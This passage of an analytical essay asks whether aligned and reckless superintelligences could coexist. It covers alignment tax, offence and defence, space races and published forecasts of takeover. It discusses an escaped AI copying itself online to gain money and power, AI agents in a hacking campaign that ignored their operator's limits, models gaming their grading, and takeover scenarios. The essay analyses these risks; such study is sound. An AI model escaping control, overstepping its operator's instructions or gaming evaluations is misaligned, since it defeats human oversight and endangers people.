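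His three conditions are that local authorities outside the leading AI's control run physical security, that the AI cannot hack all their defences at once, and that it does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He therefore prefers spreading technology widely to helping one AI win the race. Spreading technology makes a single ruler less likely but also gives reckless builders better tools, so it is safest where *r* is low.

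### What a rogue system could earn

Barak's argument depends on the reckless side staying small. Xu and Shulman ask how rich a single escaped AI could become. In their example, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars to train an AI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha has between 100 and a million times Alice's resources, so Alice would usually need a long time to catch up by reinvesting. An investor who started with a ten-thousandth of a hedge fund's money would need about 13 years to catch up if their money doubled relative to the fund's every year, and almost two centuries if they earned 10 percent a year against the fund's 5 percent.

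Alice can get rich faster by selling a copy of itself to Beta, a company that wants to compete with Alpha. What Beta would pay is limited because competition would lower the prices it could charge, and customers' loyalty to Alpha, laws against pirated software and distrust of a rogue AI would all reduce its sales. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice would be worth $1 trillion to $3 trillion, that competition would halve this, and that Beta would capture 10 to 50 percent of the market. A copy would then be worth $50 billion to $750 billion to Beta. They give the upper figure as $1.5 trillion, which seems to leave out the halving. Ben Pace commented that two sellers might undercut each other until far more than half the profit was gone.

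Xu and Shulman mainly conclude that Alice could still gain a great deal of influence. A defender with a trillion dollars would outspend Alice by 20 to 1 if Alice earned $50 billion, but by only 4 to 3 if it earned $750 billion. Alice might also steal money or sabotage its rivals, as Hobson pointed out, so its lawful earnings don't set an upper limit on its power.

### Digital, biological and physical attacks

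The most recent evidence comes from computer security. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes a campaign that began at the end of August, in which one operator used a few hundred AI agents to break into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap model with downloadable weights and ignored the operator's instruction to avoid 28 countries.

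They used flaws that had become public only four days earlier. Publishing a fix can help attackers because it shows them the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google found an AI framework built to do this. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that better defensive tools protect only the organisations that invest in them, and many schools can't afford to.

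Other evidence is less alarming. After an intelligence warning in June, software makers released fixes at record rates, and as of late September Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes ways defenders can use AI too, including to make systems harder to break into.

Some routes of attack can still be very expensive to defend. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in proposed software fixes. Attacking this way cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated checks caught only about 62 percent of attempts. If *r* were 1,000 on every route, aligned systems would need 99.9 percent of all resources. But human experts now spend hours or days reviewing such fixes, and an aligned superintelligence could presumably review them much more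 cheaply.

Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run, because programmers with superintelligent tools could find every serious flaw in their software before releasing it. He admits that an attacker who got such tools first would find many flaws. His forecast matches the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when the flaws run out. The forecast is more plausible for a small program that controls a water supply than for all the world's software. More capable AI also needs more protection. In the model from *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a company should spend √(λθ) − 1 units on defence for each unit of AI it deploys, where λ measures the loss from a break-in and θ measures the AI's capability. If λ is 4 and capability rises from 1 to 4, the company should triple its defence per unit of AI.

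Defenders of computers can also recover from a successful attack. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares a defender that can invest only in finding flaws with one that can also invest in faster repair. When attacks were very cheap, the second defender put all its extra investment into repair. Its systems spent 62 percent less time under the attacker's control, and its total costs were 38 percent lower.

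Fast repair helps far less after a biological attack, because nobody can bring back the dead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and warns that AI may increase that advantage. Defenders may not be able to overcome it even with a better AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable system for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one.

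Buterin proposes defences that don't require a cure for each disease. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection by 3 and a stronger immune response by 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A patient who would otherwise infect 15 people would infect fewer than one on average, and outbreaks would die out. With a tenfold reduction, the low end of his range, each patient would still infect 1.5 others and the disease would keep spreading. People would also have to install most of these defences before an attack.

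Physical attacks take longer to prepare because the attacker has to build and move weapons, which defenders may notice. The old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's forces also favours defenders, but it describes armies trying to take territory, and an attacker that only wants to kill people doesn't need to hold any ground. Buterin accepts that his biological defences would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones, though he expects people could find ways to defend against the drones.

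### What a lower tax cannot change

Reducing the alignment tax makes defensive computing power more effective, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to use more computing power for defence. In the example with 90 units of aligned computing power and a tenth of it used for defence, removing a 10 percent tax raises effective defence from 8.1 units to 9. Keeping the tax but using a fifth for defence would raise it to 16.2. In peacetime, owners may prefer to use that extra tenth for medicine or profit, while a reckless system preparing an attack can put all its computing power into the attack.

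Even with no alignment tax, a system whose goals exactly matched its principals' goals would have to wait for their decisions and obey their laws, unless they gave up control. Some of this delay could count as alignment tax in the broadest sense, but tests that compare models' scores don't measure it.

Human fragility is harder to offset, because the aligned side fails if everyone dies, even if it wins the war. Shelters, clean air and secure water systems have to be ready before the attack, so a delay in building aligned systems may do more harm here than a small loss of performance. A low alignment tax helps if it gives people more time and resources to prepare.

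Some attacks may be impractical to defend against once they begin. The commenter who disagreed with Barak gave the example of vacuum decay, where the only protection would be to stop anyone from triggering it. Aligned systems would then need to inspect what every rival was doing and be able to stop it. If they could do that everywhere, they would be a singleton, and reckless systems would survive only if the aligned systems let them.

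## Which values win if competition never ends

Even if aligning an AI took no extra resources and aligned systems could protect people from attack, those systems could still fall behind over the centuries because of what their principals want. People like to rest, enjoy themselves, help the weak and think before they act. A rival that does none of this can put the same resources into growing.

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith says he is sure that people will not be able to compete with AIs as workers, but he thinks their values might still compete, because AIs could do the work on their behalf. Similarly, parents who hire a security guard don't have to be good at fighting to keep their children safe. If AIs do the work, any remaining competitive disadvantage comes from the values themselves.

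### Agents that want only to grow

If two AIs both want to turn galaxies into, say, happy lives or paperclips, neither wants to use up half of them racing each other. They can agree to slow down, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make such agreements easier to keep.

He worries more about what he calls "locust-like" values. An agent with these values wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, so it might burn a whole galaxy to travel to the next one 1 percent faster. An AI that wanted paperclips would gladly sign a treaty against this, since it needs the galaxies to make them. The locust-like agent has no reason to sign, because it wants to burn galaxies. Its rivals can't usefully copy its strategy, since they would destroy the things they were competing for.

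A locust-like AI that expected to lose a war might still agree to a border, because a small territory to consume is better for it than none. But its neighbours would then have to defend that border against an agent that puts all its resources into expansion.

Carlsmith concedes that it is "a little cheat-sy" to search all possible values for the ones that cause the most trouble. Perhaps nobody will ever build an agent with those values. But an AI that comes to value money or territory for its own sake may grow faster than one that values them only as a means, so competition could push ordinary values partway toward the troublesome ones.

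### Scruples, reflection and drift

Less extreme rivals can also have an advantage if they are willing to use strategies that do harm in themselves. Suppose a plan would raise a side's share of resources from 50 to 60 percent but cause suffering that its principals consider as bad as losing 15 percent. They will reject it, and a rival that doesn't mind the suffering can gain the ten percentage points. Carlsmith takes limited comfort from the success of liberal societies, because about a hundred years of history tests only a few of the possible ways to organise power.

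An agent that doesn't stop to reflect can also move first, even if it would regret its choice on further thought. Pausing to think puts an agent well behind its rivals while power doubles every few months, but a year's delay matters far less in a race to distant galaxies. Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that on a journey of about a billion light-years, it is worth waiting a year to travel faster by a billionth of the speed of light.

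Value drift is a gradual change in goals as systems learn, copy themselves or design successors. An agent that doesn't care what goals its successors have can save the effort of checking them. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of keeping its predecessor's values, the original values have only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 generations. At 99.99 percent per generation, the chance rises to 99 percent. Computers can compare copies and correct errors, so accidental changes should be much rarer than mutations in animals. But error correction protects only what a system has stored, and if the system keeps learning, its values can change without any copying error.

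A careful side could hold back from expanding because it fears that its values will drift. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers a probe sent to a galaxy billions of light-years away. It could exchange only a few thoughts with its makers over billions of years. If they expected its values to diverge from theirs, they would have little reason to send it, and a rival less concerned about drift could take the galaxy.

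### Saving and spending

People also want to enjoy some of their resources now. In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI with 1 percent of the world's resources invests all of them in future influence, while humans invest a tenth of theirs and consume the rest. The AI then supplies 1 of every 10.9 units invested, so it ends up with about 9 percent of all influence. More generally, if the aligned side has a share *s* and invests a fraction *b* of it, while its rival invests everything, the aligned side's final share is

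*sb* / (*sb* + 1 − *s*).

An aligned side that starts with 90 percent keeps 82 percent if it invests half of its resources, but only 47 percent if it invests a tenth.

Christiano considers this a one-time loss that does not affect the rest of his argument. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value, and that people might, on reflection, wish they had saved more.

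The loss compounds if people keep spending at the same rate. Suppose investments return 5 percent a year. An AI that reinvests all its returns grows by 5 percent, while people who reinvest a tenth of theirs grow by 0.5 percent. If the AI starts with 1 percent of the total, it has 8 percent after 50 years, 45 percent after 100 and 88 percent after 150.

People can avoid this if their spending grows more slowly than their wealth. An aligned side that controlled all of the Sun's energy output could give everyone alive a thousand times as much energy as they use today and still invest nearly all of it. Saving is a serious handicap early on, when human needs take up much of the economy, or later if people's appetites grow without limit.

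### Values that win converts

A side can save everything and still shrink if people stop sharing its values. Some ideas spread because they are true or useful, and others because they are flattering or easy to explain. Suppose that each year 2 percent of the people in one group adopt a second group's values, and 1 percent of the second group adopt the first's. The first group will shrink towards a third of the population, even if it began with 99 percent. If people take their wealth and votes with them when they switch, the second group also gains power, although nobody has stolen or destroyed anything.

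An aligned AI could protect its principals' values by keeping persuasive messages away from them. But people also improve their values by hearing new arguments, so a careful side wants to stay open to them. An AI with fixed goals can try to persuade others without risk of being converted.

### Hanson's race to the frontier

Locust-like behaviour can develop even if nobody intends it. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) imagined colonists who settle at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. He assumed that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. In his model, colonists' values vary or can change, each colony chooses its own strategy, and the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest travellers to take over the frontier.

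Suppose each frontier colony launches a million seeds and ten of them reach new oases. The number of colonies grows tenfold each generation, so a colony can afford to give up some of this growth for speed. It might launch earlier, or build fewer and faster seeds, and still leave at least one descendant. Its descendants then pull ahead of everyone else's and become the new frontier. If *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* is the number it has to launch for one to survive on average, this continues until

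*N* / *A* = 1.

At that point, each colony puts everything it has gathered into launches that leave a single surviving successor.

Tougher seeds become much more valuable under these conditions. Hanson calculates that a million seeds that can travel twice as far through space are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones, because if one ordinary seed in a million survives the first half of a journey, only one in a trillion survives the whole journey.

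Hanson (2003) argued on a mailing list that only unified control over the universe could take over from evolution in the long run. In an essay, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era". A treaty among the first colonists might prevent the race, but making one would be much harder after their descendants had scattered.

But the frontier is only a small part of the colonised universe. In 1998 Dai asked whether the pressure would apply only at the borders and leave the interior fairly untouched. Hanson (1998) doubted it would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see. In his own model, few colonists remain far behind the frontier and large amounts of resources there go unused. A slower civilisation might therefore find plenty left over.

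### A contest for a second galaxy

Dai later used a simple game to show how much two rivals might waste. Each owns half of one galaxy, and they compete for a second by burning some of what they own. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A gets a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the new galaxy. A's final holdings are

½ − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

A should keep burning until the last unit burned wins exactly one unit of the new galaxy. This happens when

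*b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1.

The two sides are in the same position, so *a* and *b* are both a quarter of a galaxy. Each side burns half its holdings, gets half of the new galaxy and ends up with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy without racing, each would have ended up with a whole galaxy.

Now suppose B is locust-like and burns its entire half. A could match it, but would then have only half of the new galaxy. A does better to burn about 0.21 and accept a smaller share of the new galaxy.

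| Contest | Ordinary side burns | Ordinary side ends with | Rival ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides agree not to race | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two ordinary sides race | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| An ordinary side races a locust-like one | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The result depends on the size of the prize. If the sides were competing for nine more galaxies instead of one, the ordinary side would also burn everything it had, and each side would end up with four and a half. The locust-like side would have no advantage, and the race would waste only one galaxy in ten. A patient civilisation can therefore expand as fast as a locust-like one while much is left to win, and start to enjoy its resources when little is left. The only extra thing its probes would have to carry is instructions to do something good later, which would add almost nothing to their weight.

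The race also has an end, because the universe is expanding. Only galaxies now within about 16 billion light-years can ever be reached.

The waste grows with the number of competitors. If ten equal sides share the first galaxy and compete for the second, each uses up 90 percent of its resources.

### How much a real race would burn

Dai's game assumes that a side always wins more by burning more resources. Ryan Greenblatt's best guess is that a side could launch an enormous number of probes at nearly the highest possible speed with a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more would gain little. Dai replied that a side could use the extra resources for more ships and escorts, and that probes might have to stop often and compete again at each stop.

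Sandberg's calculations partly support Greenblatt. If a civilisation turns a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and uses the rest, with perfect efficiency, as energy to launch them, they travel at

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. Turning half of the mass into probes gives 87 percent of the speed of light, and turning a tenth into probes gives 99.5 percent. On a journey of a billion light-years, ignoring the universe's expansion, the faster probes save about 150 million years. Reducing the fraction to a hundredth saves only about 5 million more.

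A small lead in resources might still be enough to win everything. In Sandberg's simplest case, the richer of two groups sends equally heavy probes to the same destinations as its rival, spends its extra resources on speed and gets everywhere first. An aligned side with 49 percent of all resources could then win nothing, whereas Dai's game would give it nearly half. The poorer group can do better if it launches in secret or chooses its targets at random. Dust and radiation may also set a maximum safe speed, and once both sides reach it, the richer one can't go any faster. A low maximum would therefore help an aligned side with a slight handicap.

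Sandberg's probes also make a few very long journeys instead of the many short ones that Hanson's colonists make, so the probes go through fewer generations in which selection and value drift can act.

### War between settled galaxies

Civilisations with good values would also have to defend any territory they win. Millidge's essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* considers a war between two mature civilisations that each use the energy of a whole galaxy. He concludes that an attacker would need far more resources than a well-prepared defender.

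Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, illustrated the argument in 2026 with an attack on the Milky Way from Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. By his figures, a laser powered by a whole galaxy could destroy the Earth in about a thousandth of a second, without warning. But the attacker would be aiming at where its target had been 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so billions of small habitats on changing orbits would be almost impossible to hit.

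A missile could steer, but at 90 percent of the speed of light it would arrive about a quarter of a million years after the light from its launch. The defender would only have to push it slightly off course. An invading fleet would have to slow down, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a loss.

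These arguments are weaker against an attacker that wants destruction for its own sake, and they don't apply to a young civilisation on only a few planets. *Colder Wars*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, argues that deterrence will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are "nigh-guaranteed". Both views could be right at different stages. Aligned and reckless superintelligences would start out on the same planet, where an attacker wouldn't have to wait millions of years for news of its target.

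A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that defence has the advantage in space, and so estimates that leaving locust-like agents alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. This may be too optimistic, because if settled galaxies are easy to defend, whoever arrives first keeps them, even if it is a locust-like agent. Wiblin himself concludes that a fairly brief period of settlement probably decides who owns what.

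An aligned side might not try to settle space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that companies, police forces, armies or governments may control the friendly AIs. The people in charge might oppose settling space, or it might lie outside their organisation's mandate. Their AIs could then defend the Earth perfectly but still lose nearly all the rest of the universe.

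### What competition might preserve

Millidge doubts that competition would eliminate all values. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no one species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Carlsmith points out that competitiveness has no single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

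Competition can reward kindness as well as variety, because cooperative groups often defeat uncooperative ones. Millidge thinks that friendship, anger at cheats and ideas such as justice developed largely because they help groups work together. Competing AIs might develop something similar.

He says this requires agents with roughly equal power, something to gain from cooperating, good communication and a memory of how others have behaved. The earlier example of a pact between two AIs shows why memory matters. If one betrayal ends cooperation for good, an AI that breaks the pact gains 10 once but loses 30 in every later round. Keeping the pact is then at least as good as breaking it whenever the chance of another round is at least 25 percent.

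Superintelligences may not meet all of these conditions, because one might become much stronger than the others or several might merge. Millidge also thinks people follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't calculate exactly when stealing would pay. An AI that could calculate this might cooperate almost all the time without having what philosophers would call values.

I find his argument more convincing for cooperation among AIs than for kindness towards people. If an AI would gain 50 a year from trading with humans and 55 from using their land itself, it does better by taking the land, however often they deal with each other, unless someone stronger objects. Carlsmith likewise notes that cooperation doesn't always extend to the weak.

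He still thinks a locust-like world might contain some good. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. He compares such a world to nature today, which some people see as a mixture of good and bad. But he thinks a terrible result is plausible enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

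A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that competition rewards goodness, since companies in a market compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve those who can pay. If one AI wants staples and another wants paperclips, a market may serve both very well and produce nothing that matters to anyone else.

### The dangers of limiting competition

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require considerable limits on competition, at least with locust-like agents. A government might ban their creation, or restrict reproduction, military power, new technology or space settlement. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. The people in charge might become tyrants, or be incompetent and suppress every newcomer with a better idea. Their own values could also drift.

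The commenter's estimate gives a rough way to compare the dangers of competition and tyranny. Suppose unlimited competition would lose 20 percent of the future's value, and limits on it would prevent all of this loss but might lead to tyranny. If tyranny would destroy all value, the limits are worth having only if the chance of tyranny is below 20 percent. If tyranny would destroy half, they are worth having up to a 40 percent chance. Someone who expects competition to destroy most of what matters should accept a greater risk of tyranny.

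Millidge hopes for limits that don't need a ruler. If most AIs are aligned, even to somewhat different values, they have a strong incentive to band together against one that wants to turn everything into paperclips. Many agents would then share the power to intervene, but the approach depends on the aligned ones keeping their majority and noticing the threat in time.

The danger of tyranny also depends on what the limits cover. Hanson's race happens because nobody owns the empty stars. If rivals divided them in advance, they would have much less reason to burn resources to get there first. They would have to enforce the division while everyone still lived in one solar system, since a probe near the speed of light is very hard to catch. That would mean inspecting every launch site, but people could still live and think as they liked. A ban on locust-like values would require inspecting the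 goals of every AI, and perhaps of every person able to build one. An authority that could do this could also find and silence anyone who disagreed with it.

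## Why a lasting mixture is usually judged unlikely

In every contest described so far, aligned and reckless superintelligences already exist together. Some researchers doubt that both kinds would ever exist at once. Others expect both to appear but think the balance between them would not last long.

### Whether both kinds would appear

In a thought experiment by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, each new system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. It is part of their work on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. With 50 systems, if each system's alignment is independent of the others', the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent. If the systems are instead either all aligned or all unaligned, that chance is 10 percent. The average number of aligned systems is five in both cases, but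 in the second case aligned and unaligned systems never coexist.

If the systems were independent, better alignment methods would not prevent a mixture. If each of the 50 systems had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one fails would still be 99.5 percent. Each system would need a 98.6 percent chance of success to give an even chance that none fails.

In 2020 Evan Hubinger argued that aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist at the same time. Training a leading system costs far more than running it, so its owner will deploy many copies, and most other organisations will rent one. A competitor that builds its own will follow the method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. The first systems will also help to build their successors and will probably pass on their alignment, or lack of it. By the time careless builders can afford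 a similar system, Hubinger expects the best ones to be far ahead.

A commenter supported Hubinger with the example of fighter planes. Rival air forces fly similar aircraft, and very different designs seldom compete on equal terms except when distant civilisations first make contact. But similar planes can serve opposite sides. Rohin Shah expected developers to share algorithms but not the data they use for fine-tuning, the later training that fits a model to its job, and he thought alignment depended heavily on that data. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a very general system mostly determines which task it does, without changing whether it sincerely tries to do it.

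Developers seem to share some weaknesses. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports Christiano's worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If every laboratory trains its models this way, the models may all fail for the same reason.

However, anyone with a model's weights can retrain an aligned model to be reckless, while nobody knows an equally easy way to align a reckless one. Suppose the shared method has a 10 percent chance of working and, if it works, people strip the safeguards from five of the 50 systems. A mixture then has only a 10 percent chance of arising, but if it does, the aligned side would start with 90 percent of the systems. The world could reach the starting point of the strategy-stealing argument this way.

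### Why one aligned system may not be enough

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity may need a "critical mass" of aligned systems. The table shows how the chance of reaching one depends on how strongly alignment is correlated across 50 equally powerful systems. In the middle column, the systems are ten copies of each of five independent models.

| Outcome | 50 independent systems | Five models, ten copies each | One shared fate |
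|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 aligned | 99.5% | 41% | 10% |
| At least 10 aligned | 2.5% | 41% | 10% |
| At least 13 aligned | 0.1% | 8% | 10% |
| At least 25 aligned | Almost 0% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Both kinds exist | 99.5% | 41% | 0% |

Thirteen systems is about a quarter of the total, which is what the aligned side needs if defence takes a third of the resources that attack does and all the reckless systems attack together. If each system's alignment is independent of the others', at least one will almost certainly side with humans, but the aligned systems will almost certainly be too weak to protect them. When protecting humans takes a quarter of the systems or more, humans have the best odds if the systems are either all aligned or all reckless. But even the good outcome would then leave no reckless systems, so there would be no mixture.

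Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that even a small aligned group could gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

### Whether the second system would have time

Even if builders produce both kinds, the first system might defeat the others before they can protect themselves. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AGI takes a time *A* to plan and carry out an attack. The second begins its development later by a lag *L*, and needs a time *D* to prepare a defence. The first one wins if

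*A* < *L* + *D*.

In the model, both systems are assumed to take the same time to become powerful, so that time doesn't affect the outcome. For example, an attack that takes 30 days fails against a rival that starts 15 days later and needs three days to prepare, but succeeds if the rival starts 60 days later.

The two philosophers show how to turn guesses about these times into a forecast. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, might put the chance that a single system prevails at 92 percent or more. This figure is only an illustration, but they argue provisionally that the lag and the defence will each probably take longer than the attack.

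In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that a rival usually needs less time to resist domination than the leader needs to achieve it. That would make *D* smaller than *A*, so several systems could survive if the lag were short enough. The model also assumes that the first system attacks as soon as it can. An aligned system might refuse to, and a reckless one could then catch up, resulting in a mixture.

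### How small risks add up

If a balance has the same chance *h* of breaking down every year, its chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)ᵀ.

| Yearly risk of breakdown | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Even a yearly risk that seems tolerable will therefore end almost any mixture if it continues for long enough. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a mixture would need a yearly risk of no more than about one in 1.4 billion.

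Faster research makes the Cold War a poor guide, and it would also raise the yearly risk of the balance ending. Suppose a year's worth of ideas at today's pace carries a 0.1 percent risk. If research runs 100 times faster, the risk rises to about 10 percent a year, and the balance has a 37 percent chance of lasting a decade.

The risk could also fall, as rivals build defences or move further apart. If it starts at 1 percent a year and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the balance has an 82 percent chance of lasting forever. A commenter in one discussion of such worlds didn't mind if the balance was only temporarily stable, because it could still outlast the stars.

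Simon Goldstein, one of the philosophers behind the polarity problem, gives reasons to think the risk would not be negligible at first. His paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that misjudgements and broken promises are especially likely between humans and AIs with roughly human abilities. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to see how it reasons, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information. An aligned superintelligence could reduce these problems by negotiating for humans, but those humans would still have to believe what it told them about its rival.

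A mixture could end without disaster if the aligned side wins. If the balance of power has a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year, it has a 63 percent chance of breaking down within a century. If the aligned side would win nine out of ten breakdowns, the chance of a reckless victory within that century is about 6 percent.

### Herd's argument about proliferation

Seth Herd thinks that widely held AGI could end in catastrophe even if alignment is solved, and he warns that whoever attacks first will probably win. He expects the first AGIs to obey their owners, partly because the people in charge like power and partly because obedience is probably easier to build than good values.

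One AGI's owner could prevent the danger with a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone else from building a rival system. Herd doubts this will happen. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI will have to rely on sabotage and surveillance, which could fail or start a nuclear war, and its owners may not dare to try. If no pivotal act succeeds, the number of self-improving AGIs keeps growing until somebody orders an attack.

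The growing number of owners matters as much as the character of any one of them. If each owner has a 0.1 percent chance per year of launching a successful attack, a world with nine owners has a 59 percent chance of at least one successful attack within a century. With 1,000 owners, the chance is 63 percent in the first year alone. Herd points out that the nuclear standoff has held so far with only nine participants.

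One commenter saw a contradiction in the argument, because if the first attacker can win and stay in power, then a pivotal act must also be feasible, and a responsible owner could carry it out first. One reply was that such an act might be possible but bloody, so decent owners would delay and the worst one might act first. Another commenter thought owners would avoid disaster because they would all have superhuman advice. That is reassuring if all the owners want to avoid war, but less so if one would accept great destruction in order to rule.

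After the discussion, Herd thought that the world could survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless they found ways to cooperate that nobody has thought of yet. He hopes the danger will be so obvious to the first owners that they agree to stop the spread of AGI and share its benefits widely. His argument does not depend on any superintelligence being reckless, so a low alignment tax would not refute it. A low tax might worsen the problem by making obedient systems available to more people.

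### Yudkowsky and D'Angelo on a balance of power

Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, once asked Eliezer Yudkowsky on Twitter for the best arguments against a more hopeful scenario, in which many people would have strong AI and a balance of power between the systems would keep the law in force. Yudkowsky answered with his warning about alliances among superintelligences, saying there would be a balance of power among them, "but not with us in it".

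D'Angelo replied that lawyers are in a similar position. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other more often than with any client, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky objected that lawyers could not casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo doubted that AIs would want to, since people kill an ant that gets into the house without hunting down every ant outside. Yudkowsky thought they might have several reasons: humans could build competing superintelligences, the AIs might boil the oceans to cool their power plants, and they could use the atoms in human bodies.

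He granted that even a slight concern for people would be enough to save them in some form, because an AI could store and run copies of their minds using trivial resources. In his view, nobody knows how to reliably give an AI even that preference.

Yudkowsky's worry about coalitions has some historical support. As another commenter noted, European powers fought each other constantly and still divided up Africa, so their rivalry did little to protect the people who lived there. But Yudkowsky was describing a world with no aligned superintelligence, and he said that building at least one AI that did not want to exterminate people "is indeed the alignment problem".

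### What the forecasts are about

Experts have published many estimates of the probability of disaster, but hardly any of the probability of a lasting mixture. Christiano's recent warnings attracted attention partly because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and become safe. By September 2026, he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

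In November he began the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he meant AI systems with their own goals would be in control, and even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the American military. Christiano thinks the chance of takeover is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

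A few days later, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he said the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, lists hundreds of recent mathematical results by AI among the developments that had changed Christiano's mind. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

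Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, puts the chance of takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction. Together these figures imply about a 9 percent chance that a takeover will happen within ten years and cause extinction.

In a February 2026 survey, people attending a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent and the range was 5 to 95 percent. Most of them presumably chose to work on these dangers because they already considered them serious.

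| Forecast | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, lecture | AI takeover, at full speed | 3 years | About 50% |
| Christiano, interview | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |
| Christiano, interview | Superintelligence exists, without a slowdown | 1 year | About 33% |
| Shlegeris | AI takeover | 10 years | About 35% |
| Summit survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% (median) |
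| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, illustration | One system prevails | None given | At least 92% |

Subtracting the probability of an AI takeover from 100 percent doesn't give the probability of coexistence. There may be no takeover within three years because nobody has built a superintelligence, or because one government controls all of them. Several rival reckless systems could also take over from humans and then share the world. By Christiano's definition, even a well-meaning AI guardian might count as having taken over if nobody could switch it off.

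A commenter in another discussion of worlds with many AIs gave the most direct judgement about the alignment tax. The commenter considered the defeat of aligned systems "basically guaranteed" if they take longer to build, cost more and are less capable, and the technology is widely available, even if the unaligned systems have different goals. The growth and defence models support this if the tax is large and compounds, but not if it is a one-time handicap or if defence takes few resources.

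### The best case for many AIs

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that even AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in numbers and resources. Yet in 2023 he gave humans a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding a takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He called this outcome "success without dignity" because it would depend on ordinary, flawed efforts and some luck.

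His story begins with AI at about the human level, which might be fairly easy to align because it learns ordinary human concepts from text before developers train it to act on instructions. Developers could use simple precautions, such as having some AIs look for faults in others and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Aligned systems might then greatly outnumber misaligned ones.

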